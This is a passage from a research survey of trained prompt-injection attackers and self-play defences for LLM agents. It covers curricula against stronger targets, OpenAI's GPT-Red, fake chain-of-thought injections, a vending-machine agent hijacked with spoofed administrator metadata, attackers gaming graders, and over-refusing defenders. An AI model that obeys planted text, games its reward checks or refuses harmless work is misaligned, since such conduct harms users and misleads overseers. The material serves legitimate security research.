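Some of the attack texts AutoInject found had little to do with persuasion. One odd word kept recurring, and texts containing it worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 70 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues trace the word to examples they had given the attacker.

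PISmith keeps the reward of 0 or 1 and a single target, but changes how the attacker learns from the reward. Yin, Geng and colleagues noticed two problems with ordinary group training. First, the attacker copied the first few texts that worked, so its writing became repetitive and it stopped discovering anything new. PISmith therefore adds a bonus for varied writing, which is largest when successes are rare and switches off once the writing is varied enough, since too much randomness produces gibberish. Second, the many failures outweighed the few successes, so PISmith gives successes extra weight while they are rare.

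Both changes raised the attacker's success rate against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Ordinary group training averaged 5% per attempt. The extra weight alone raised this to 9%, the bonus alone to 57%, and the two together to 87%. RL-Hammer reached 48%. These tests covered reading and answering questions and did not involve an agent.

GPT-5-nano is the most useful model for comparing the three methods, because all of them have results on it:

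| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access during training | Queries to the target and to a weaker model | Up to 260 queries to the target per case | Queries to the target |
| Reward | Success or failure on each model | Success or failure, a comparison with the best text so far and, optionally, the user's task | Success or failure, with extra weight on rare successes |
| ASR on InjecAgent, one attempt | 86% | Not tested | 95% |
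| ASR on AgentDojo | Not tested on the full benchmark | 11.5% | 24% with one attempt, 38% with ten |

InjecAgent is the easier benchmark for an attacker, because the model only has to make one wrong decision. For an attack to succeed on AgentDojo, the agent also has to choose the right tools and fill in details such as the exact amount of a transfer. The AgentDojo figures don't show whether PISmith or AutoInject is the better method, because PISmith had already trained on some of AgentDojo's tasks and used a larger attacker model, while AutoInject started from scratch on each case.

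PISmith's own figure for AgentDojo was well below what an attacker trained on a wider range of tasks could achieve. When Yin, Geng and colleagues added tasks from AgentDyn to the training, the success rate with ten attempts against the same target, GPT-5-nano, rose from 38% to 75%.

### Practising on weaker targets first

*Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 follow-up to PISmith by some of the same researchers, tested PISmith and RL-Hammer on AgentDyn against two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither method succeeded in any of the 560 cases, with ten attempts at each, so there were no successes to give extra weight to.

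The solution was a curriculum, in which the attacker practises on a weak target before moving on to harder ones. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It trained with PISmith on the same tasks at every stage, and only the target changed. The order that worked was GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, the more robust of the two GPT-5.6 models.

| Targets used in training, in order | Final test on | ASR, one attempt | ASR, ten attempts |
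|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended almost entirely on which models it practiced against. Starting with GPT-4o-mini was almost useless, even though the attacker learned to beat it. Yin, Jin and colleagues illustrate why with the texts that different attackers wrote for one case. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini wrote a loud command to cancel the user's task, which is the sort of text that developers train newer models to reject.

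The attacker trained against GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the attacker's goal as a step that had to be done first, much as WebTrap does. The researchers' instructions to the attacker never suggested this tactic, so it probably learned the tactic because it earned more reward. After training against Luna and Terra, its texts were calmer and shorter.

Before starting a training stage, the researchers can check whether it is likely to work by testing the frozen attacker on the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, with at least one success in 11 of 180 cases. That rate is too low for an effective attack, but it gave the attacker enough successes to learn from in the next stage.

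### Why ten attempts don't help as much as they should

If every attempt against Terra had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would nearly always be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.183)^10 ≈ 0.87

The measured rate was 45.0%, far below 87%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain cases. All ten attempts failed in 55% of cases, and about 41% of attempts succeeded in the remaining 45%.

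An attacker who can choose which tasks to target would pick the vulnerable ones and do much better than the 18.3% average suggests. An attacker limited to one of the resistant cases may gain little by trying again with the same model.

Clustering also slows training. If the 1.9% success rate before the Terra stage had applied equally to all cases, about 14% of groups of eight would have been informative. But only 6.1% of cases had any success in ten attempts, so the real share was probably no more than about 6%.

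Some of the clustering probably arises because the attacker trained on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, which were also in the final test. With ten attempts, it succeeded against Terra in 58.3% of GitHub cases, 45.0% of daily-life cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. The daily-life and shopping figures are better evidence of how well it could do on unfamiliar tasks.

The attacker also had large advantages. For each case, it received the user's exact request and a description of where its text would appear, whereas someone who leaves a comment on a public page usually has to guess what the next visitor's agent is doing. AgentDyn also tells agents not to ask the user for confirmation. Letting Terra reason for longer didn't help much. The attack success rate with ten attempts was 48.4% at low reasoning effort and 43.6% at high effort.

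### Attacks on models outside the training

An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, or may be unable to query it thousands of times. Yin, Jin and colleagues therefore took the attacker that had finished training on Terra and tried it on seven models that it had never practised on:

| Target | ASR, one attempt | ASR, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
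| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

AgentDyn's fixed template never succeeded against five of the first six models. It succeeded 3.6% of the time against the other, Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, which its developers had trained to resist adaptive attacks. Saban suspected that trained attackers would do far better than his handwritten templates, and the results support this, at least for tool-calling agents.

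GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, did best, with an attack success rate of 7.3%. But the attacker had practised only on other models, because the researchers couldn't afford to train one against Sol. On the GitHub cases alone, its success rate was 16.7%. Training against Terra had started from a success rate of 6.1% on the same cases, so there is some reason to expect that training against Sol would also work.

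An extra stage against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the success rate with ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The resulting attacker also succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection. Developers therefore can't assume that releasing an improved model will force attackers to start again.

The skill carried over to other tasks. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, the success rate with ten attempts was 72.5% for the Luna attacker against Luna and 29.9% for the Terra attacker against Terra. The Terra attacker's success rate ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks, so a model can be very vulnerable on some tasks even when the overall average is much lower.

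### From tool calls to a browser

The results above for RL-Hammer, AutoInject, PISmith and *Climbing the Hill* come from language models or tool-calling agents, not from agents using a browser. A tool-calling agent receives the planted text in a tool's output and can carry out the attacker's goal with a few function calls. A browser agent has to reach the right page and then carry out the goal through a series of clicks, and most of the hijacked agents in WASP never finished. Success rates in a browser could therefore be lower, but attackers there can also use images, pop-ups and routes through several pages.

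Nobody has published a test of the *Climbing the Hill* attacker in a browser, and training one there would be slow. If each attempt took one minute, trying the 99,200 texts from the RL-Hammer training one after another would take 69 days. Running many browsers at once would be faster but expensive, which is probably one reason academic researchers have mostly used tool-calling agents.

The attacker that found the resignation email, which OpenAI described in December 2025, did train against a browser agent, the one in Atlas. Before committing to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would react to it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, and can repeat the process several times.

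This combines a search with a trained attacker. The attacker uses the simulator's feedback to improve each text, and its weights retain what it learns from one attack to the next. The feedback contains much more information than a 0 or a 1. The agent's reasoning might show that it read the planted email but found the request suspicious, so the attacker can see what to fix.

OpenAI also used its most capable models as attackers, while the academic groups used small open models. OpenAI expects its attacker to become stronger as its models improve.

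OpenAI says the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. This is the most direct evidence that a trained attacker can exploit a released browser agent. But OpenAI doesn't report success rates, the number of attempts, or how closely the simulator matches the real browser, so outsiders can't compare the attacker with MUZZLE or tell whether its training added much beyond the repeated drafts.

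OpenAI has since built another attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play.

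## Training attackers and defenders against each other

PISmith and the other trained attackers practise against a target whose weights stay fixed, but in self-play the target, or defender, learns too. When the attacker finds an attack that works, training the defender makes that attack less likely to succeed again, so the attacker has to look for another. Developers hope this produces a defender that can also resist attacks nobody has written yet.

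The usual alternative is to collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, and wait for new ones. Such collections are small, so a model can learn to recognise the attacks in them without getting much better at resisting others.

### What each side is rewarded for

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained small open models through self-play. They worked on jailbreaks, not prompt injection, but the rewards raise the same problems. One model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request, disguising harmful requests and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

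A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. With *h* as the reward for avoiding harm and *f* as the reward for refusing only when it should, the defender earns:

| Request | Defender's response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | *h* − *f* |
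| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Helps | *h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Refuses | *h* − *f* |

The attacker earns the opposite amount, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request.

Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless. Without them, the defender could earn the full reward by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested another safety method, LLM-LAT, for comparison. LLM-LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the share of harmless test questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

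A web agent could avoid every planted instruction by ignoring every web page, so self-play against prompt injection has to reward the defender for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defender against an attacker that keeps searching for new injections, and it also includes cases with no attack.

Self-play reduced harmful answers in the jailbreak experiments. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before training and 37.2% afterwards. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced the rate to 50.5%. The Qwen model didn't get worse at general conversation, though the Llama model did. The researchers had to mix in ordinary conversation training to prevent a decline in the Qwen model. Without it, the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell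 from 36.9 to 21.0.

### A guarantee that holds only at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more from self-play. In a simplified version of the game, *r*(*a*, *d*) is the score for the defender's answer *d* to prompt *a*. Harmful answers score below 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone,

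*r*(*a*, *d*) ≥ 0 for every prompt *a*

The defender can always get 0 by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium can't be below 0. If even one prompt led to an answer scoring below 0, the attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average below 0. The attacker would gain by switching, so the original strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

Real training doesn't reach that point, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. X-Teaming, an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the trained 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. The guarantee also depends on the judge's score, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe.

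Training can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who adapts only to the latest opponent might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the last opponent each time without becoming harder to beat. *CoER* (2026), a method for prompt injection, deals with this by training each side against past versions of its opponent as well as the current one.

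The defender can also improve too quickly, which leaves the attacker with no successful attacks to learn from. *CoER* first trains its attacker on successful attacks that other language models wrote. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker in advance, with a curriculum, so that the defender doesn't dominate.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of self-play has seven steps:

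1. **Environment.** The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web or fixing some code, and one of several defender models. Most of the tasks are ordinary ones that OpenAI already used to train its models.
2. **Insertion point.** The program chooses where the attack will go, for instance the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
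3. **Practice.** GPT-Red writes a draft and sends it to a tool that runs the defender on it and returns the result. GPT-Red can revise and try again before it submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
4. **Validity check.** Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules, for example on its length or format. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. **Final run.** The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
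6. **Rewards.** GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
7. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. For example, if the defender ignores the attack but fails at the user's task, neither side has succeeded.

The validity check is there because an attacker will also learn to exploit the scoring. In one related experiment, the defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grader treated the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so an ordinary reply would have counted as a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this one.

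### What GPT-Red can change and see

GPT-Red can edit one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files. It can't edit files that the user has set up to instruct the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it will alter.

GPT-Red can query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often receives token log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each piece of the defender's output was. These could reveal that a failed attack came close to working, which a score of 0 alone would not. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the defender's weights. But someone attacking a released browser agent would normally get much less information, so GPT-Red is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how easily an outsider would find them.

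### Why the attacker faces many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker similarly used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

A single trick works less well against a varied group of defenders. If some resist one kind of attack and others resist another, the attacker does better by first finding out which kind of defender it is facing. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then trying the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks.

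They also checked whether the attacker forgot how to beat older defenders as it learned to beat newer ones. In a smaller self-play run, they tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever version of the defender they faced, so the attacker hadn't forgotten.

In another comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could practise on the defender, and a model trained through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker was the most robust on tests kept out of training. The experiments used direct prompt injection, in which a chat message tries to override the developer's instructions, and didn't involve web pages.

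### 84% against 13%

GPT-Red's most widely reported result is a comparison with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red*, the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

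The contestants and GPT-Red didn't compete on equal terms. Both could try an attack, see the agent's response and revise. But the organisers added GPT-5.1 partway through the competition, so contestants made fewer attempts against it than against the other models. Contestants also usually had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red had to do the same, or whether both sides got the same number of attempts.

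The 13% is also puzzling. It is more likely an average attack success rate, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, than the share of competition scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. It can't be the latter because Dziemian and colleagues report that this share was at least 35% for every model, including GPT-5.1. The lowest was for Claude Opus 4.5, which contestants broke in 13 of 37 scenarios. If OpenAI averaged over individual human attacks but scored GPT-Red on the text it chose after practising, the gap overstates GPT-Red's lead.

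Whether people or automated search does better can depend on how the people are counted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human contestants did better than the automated search when counted as a group.

GPT-Red's advantage also comes partly from practice. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Training therefore seems to help, and the comparison between the two models is more convincing evidence of this than the comparison with people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

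### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do practical work, had installed an AI-run vending machine called Vendy in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and then attacked the real agent.

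GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used made-up metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real agent, which MUZZLE's and AdvAgent's tests did not show. But the test covered only one agent, GPT-Red had an accurate copy of it to practise on, and Vendy apparently had no reliable way to check who was giving it instructions.

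In a second test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios outside its training. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. GPT-5.5, attacking with the same set-up, made similar progress on the easy scenarios but got stuck on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each attacker did the exercise three times. Ten scenarios aren't many, but the shared set-up makes this comparison fairer than the one with people.

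### Fake chains of thought

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write attack text in the same style. An agent that reads this text, for example in a search result, can mistake it for its own earlier reasoning and act on the conclusion. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, a researcher on the project compares this to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

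Like other injections, the attack exploits the fact that the model receives its own notes and the web page in one stream of text. But it doesn't need to persuade the model to follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI reports that the success rates of such attacks against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. In self-play, they tended to appear late, after the defender had learned to resist direct commands to ignore its instructions.

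OpenAI presented this as a new class of attack. After MIT Technology Review published its story, outside researchers told the magazine they had found a very similar attack at around the same time. It was part of their winning entry in a contest that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. The magazine added a note to its article, and OpenAI updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. OpenAI also replied that GPT-Red had found its attack before the other team first described theirs in a blog post.

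Contestants in the public competition also used fake reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their attacks into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. That is far below 95%, but the contestants were attacking many models in different scenarios, usually with the models' own reasoning switched off.

Several groups found the attack independently, which matters more for security than the dispute over who was first. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that others can't misuse it, but that doesn't stop them from developing the same techniques.

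### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 doesn't appear to have been one of these defenders, but OpenAI used the finished attacker to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of these injections by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and saved the stronger half for testing.

The published results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the test:

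| Test | Failure rate of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Contestants' attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| A collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain held out of training | Between 11% and 50% |

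The 0.05% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust version. The "under 23%" figure comes from MIT Technology Review, which reports that over 90% of the same attacks worked on GPT-5.

The lowest rates are the least informative for web agents. The 0% comes from replaying old attacks, which can't adapt to a new model. The 0.05% is for direct injections, whereas the main threat to a web agent is text planted in pages and emails. The last row is a harder test because it includes attacks selected for their strength and an entire domain left out of the injection training, coding agents. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, though, since Wallace and colleagues warn that mislabelled and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score.

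The competition scenarios are the closest to what a web agent faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a rate of about 3.8% for "stronger" prompt injections, which is probably the same result as the one in the table. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.038)^100 ≈ 98%

of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in certain cases. On the other hand, these tests left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI puts around its released products, so a real attacker might do worse than 3.8% per attempt.

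A model can also look robust because it refuses too much. OpenAI says it tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the model doesn't reject legitimate requests by default. Its post gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, the extra robustness made the model less useful. Liu and colleagues published both the gains and the losses for each of their models.

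### Resisting a training partner and being hard to exploit

A model that GPT-Red can rarely beat may still be easy to exploit. Exploitability depends on the best attack available to the adversary, and GPT-Red's attacks are only a sample of the possible attacks. The Go program KataGo also learned through self-play, yet specially trained adversaries beat it, and new adversaries beat the versions that researchers had tried to fix.

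GPT-Red also finished training before the final version of GPT-5.6 existed. It could practise on GPT-5.6 while writing each attack, but OpenAI doesn't report updating GPT-Red's weights against that model. Training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 would give a closer estimate of how exploitable GPT-5.6 is.

GPT-Red's training leaves out some attacks. It edits one tool response or a few files, so it can't learn to plant several texts along a route through a site, as WebTrap does. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns. Its goals are also limited to harms such as stealing data or running harmful code, which don't include hiding a fee until checkout or ranking a shop's worst deals first. A defender could therefore resist every GPT-Red attack and still make a bad purchase from a shop that uses these tactics.

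*Climbing the Hill* provides some evidence from a separately trained attacker. With ten attempts per case, the small attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It is tempting to compare these numbers with OpenAI's 0.05%, but almost everything about the tests is different:

- **The model.** OpenAI's figure is for Sol. The other two are for Luna and Terra, and OpenAI doesn't say whether those versions had the same training against GPT-Red's attacks. The small attacker had trained against both of them.
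- **The attack.** OpenAI's figure is for direct injections. Yin and colleagues planted text in tool outputs on AgentDyn, where the agents can't ask the user for confirmation.
- **The number of attempts.** OpenAI averages over individual attempts, while the other figures count a case as lost if any of ten attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the rate against Terra was 18.3%.

The results for Luna and Terra are also hard to use as evidence about self-play, because OpenAI may not have trained them on GPT-Red's attacks the way it trained Sol. If it did, that training didn't protect them from an attacker that was trained differently. If it didn't, their weakness isn't evidence against self-play. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training, so only OpenAI can settle this at the moment.

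### OpenAI's "flywheel"

Wallace and colleagues expect self-play to improve safety in a self-reinforcing cycle, which they call a flywheel. A stronger attacker helps train a more robust model, which gives the next attacker a harder opponent to learn from. Each new generation of models also gives both sides a more capable starting point.

OpenAI's results fit this so far. The company used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train several models before GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI also reports that Sol failed one sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection test as its best model from four months earlier. But these models differed in other ways too. To measure how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and it hasn't published such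 a comparison.

The flywheel might slow down because an attacker learns from its successes, which become rare as the defender improves. If every attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, only about 0.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from. OpenAI can partly avoid this by including weaker defenders and by giving the attacker detailed feedback from its practice runs. Even so, a more robust defender gives a better learning signal only while the attacker can still beat it sometimes.

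Almost all of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the defenders and most of the tests. It also sells the models that the results make look safer. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results look "very promising", but she hadn't reproduced them.

Rivals can train attackers too, even if they can't build one as good as GPT-Red. OpenAI's researchers told the magazine that GPT-Red took more than a year and enormous computing resources, and that a copycat would be unlikely to match it. But an adversary only needs an attacker that can beat the particular agent it wants to exploit, and a model with 4 billion parameters was enough to beat Luna in most cases.

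The defender has some advantages. OpenAI can practise attacks on a model before releasing it, use information that outsiders can't see, and update every copy once it finds a weakness. An outside attacker has to start again with less information, though the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* kept much of its skill against models it had never encountered, including the newer GPT-6-Luna.

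## When the adversary is another agent

GPT-Red and the other trained attackers usually write text, put it where the target will read it, and wait for the result. A counterpart agent can hold a conversation with its target and change tactics after every reply. It might persuade the target to accept a worse price, use permissions that the adversary lacks, or pass an attack on to other agents.

Researchers have studied these exchanges almost entirely in simulations. Two demonstrations used live systems, one involving Amazon's shopping assistant and the other GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine in OpenAI's office.

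### How a price divides the gains

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen et al., July 2026) describes a simulated sale of a stroller caddy listed at $34.99. The seller's agent could not sell below its cost of $18.75, and the buyer's agent had a budget of $38.37. Neither agent knew the other's limit.

If *C* is the seller's cost, *B* the buyer's budget and *P* the price, the seller gains *P* − *C* and the buyer gains *B* − *P*. The two gains always add up to *B* − *C*, which here is $19.62. The price only decides who gets how much of it:

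| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.00 | $0.25 | $19.37 | 1% |
| $28.56 (halfway) | $9.81 | $9.81 | 50% |
| $32.50 | $13.75 | $5.87 | 70% |

The agents agreed on $32.50, which was $3.94 more than the halfway price. Both sides gained and stayed within their limits, and neither planted any instructions. The seller had learned to get prices like this through reinforcement learning. Before that training, the same model sold a stroller caddy to another buyer for $19.00.

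### Training a buyer

The buyer in that sale had also been trained to negotiate. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an April study by much the same group, describes how it was trained. The buyer started as Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and practiced buying products from an untrained copy of itself. The products and list prices came from Amazon price records.

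On each turn, an agent writes some private reasoning, a message to the other side and a formal move, such as an offer or an acceptance. The other side never receives the reasoning. Because the formal moves record the price, a program can calculate the reward without a language model as judge:

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

A buyer who gets the product at the seller's cost earns a reward of 1. Spending the whole budget or walking away earns 0. For some products, the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer should walk away because any deal would give it a negative reward. Offering more than the budget or breaking the required format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

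The program also rejected any reply in which the seller went below its cost, because the buyer might otherwise have learned to confuse the seller into selling at a loss. All of the buyer's gains therefore came from prices the seller was allowed to accept.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases over 60 rounds of training:

1. **Lower opening offers (rounds 0–12).** The untrained model opened close to its budget. It soon learned that a lower opening offer led to a lower price.
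2. **Deadlock (rounds 12–20).** It opened so low that sellers walked away. Conversations got longer and fewer of them ended in a deal.
3. **Concession (rounds 20–30).** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the number of deals recovered.
4. **Persuasion (rounds 30–60).** It lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking, and about 90% of the negotiations where a deal was possible ended in one.

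The buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its whole budget when the seller asked for $60. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30.

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 products that they had kept out of training, first with the seller it had trained against and then with GPT-5.4 as the seller:

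| Buyer | Reward, familiar seller | Deals closed | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92% | 0.408 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 92% | 0.182 | 91% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73% | −0.274 | 61% |

The trained buyer got 84% of the available gains on the deals it closed with the familiar seller, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. It also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The refusing seller was by far the hardest, and the trained buyer earned a reward of only 0.117 against it.

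GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer can serve as a baseline for measuring how exploitable the sellers are. The trained buyer earned 0.364 more than GPT-5.4 did against the familiar seller (0.766 versus 0.402), and 0.226 more when GPT-5.4 was the seller. Both differences are lower bounds on the sellers' exploitability.

Hard bargaining also prevents some deals that would have benefited both users, and these averages partly hide that loss. The trained buyer failed to close a quarter of the possible deals with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer failed to close about 9%.

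### A seller that practised on the trained buyer

In the July study, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-30B to sell to three copies of the April buyer at once, while keeping the buyers fixed. One buyer had a budget well below the list price, one had a somewhat larger budget, and one could pay the list price or slightly more. The seller didn't know which was which. It could send only seven messages in total, and no more than three to any buyer, so it had to choose which buyers to focus on.

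The seller's reward for a deal, with *L* as the list price, was

*R* = (*P* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*), up to a maximum of 1

It earned 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost. This scale differs from the April study's, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. The $32.50 sale counts as 84.7% on this scale, although the seller received only 70% of the gap between its cost and the buyer's budget.

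At first, the seller offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but it stopped doing so within 12 rounds of training. It then learned to close more deals, mostly at prices barely above cost. It began to find the buyer with the largest budget and hold out for a high price only after round 30.

When selling the stroller caddy, for example, the seller answered each buyer with the full list price. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, while the other two made no comparable increases. The seller took these increases as a sign that this buyer could pay the most, and accepted the $32.50.

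On products kept out of training, the trained seller reached a deal in 82.8% of its negotiations and got 70.0% of the available gains on those deals. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning reached a deal in 68.0% and got 18.1%. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers, so it could have learned who could pay most, but it sold to the richest one in only 38.2% of its deals, compared with 99.5% for the trained seller.

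These results look a lot like what happened to KataGo. A seller that had practised against the April buyer got 70% of the gains from it, while none of the 12 sellers without that training got more than about 19%. Someone who saw only those 12 results might have concluded that the buyer was hard to exploit.

In a broader test, the seller faced five buyers with less predictable budgets, who could choose their own opening offers. It got 77% of the available gains on the deals it closed, but closed only 70.7% of its negotiations. GPT-5.1 got 42% of the gains on its deals and closed 95.1% of its negotiations. The trained seller still had the higher average reward, 0.540 against 0.400. But all five buyers were saved versions from the same April training run, so the test doesn't show how the seller would do against an unrelated agent or a person.

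Companies already automate some negotiations. Liu and colleagues mention Facebook Marketplace, where software drafts replies to several buyers at once, and Walmart, which uses an automated system to agree on contracts with thousands of small suppliers. The researchers describe the current tools as mostly reactive. Neither study tested its negotiators on a live marketplace.

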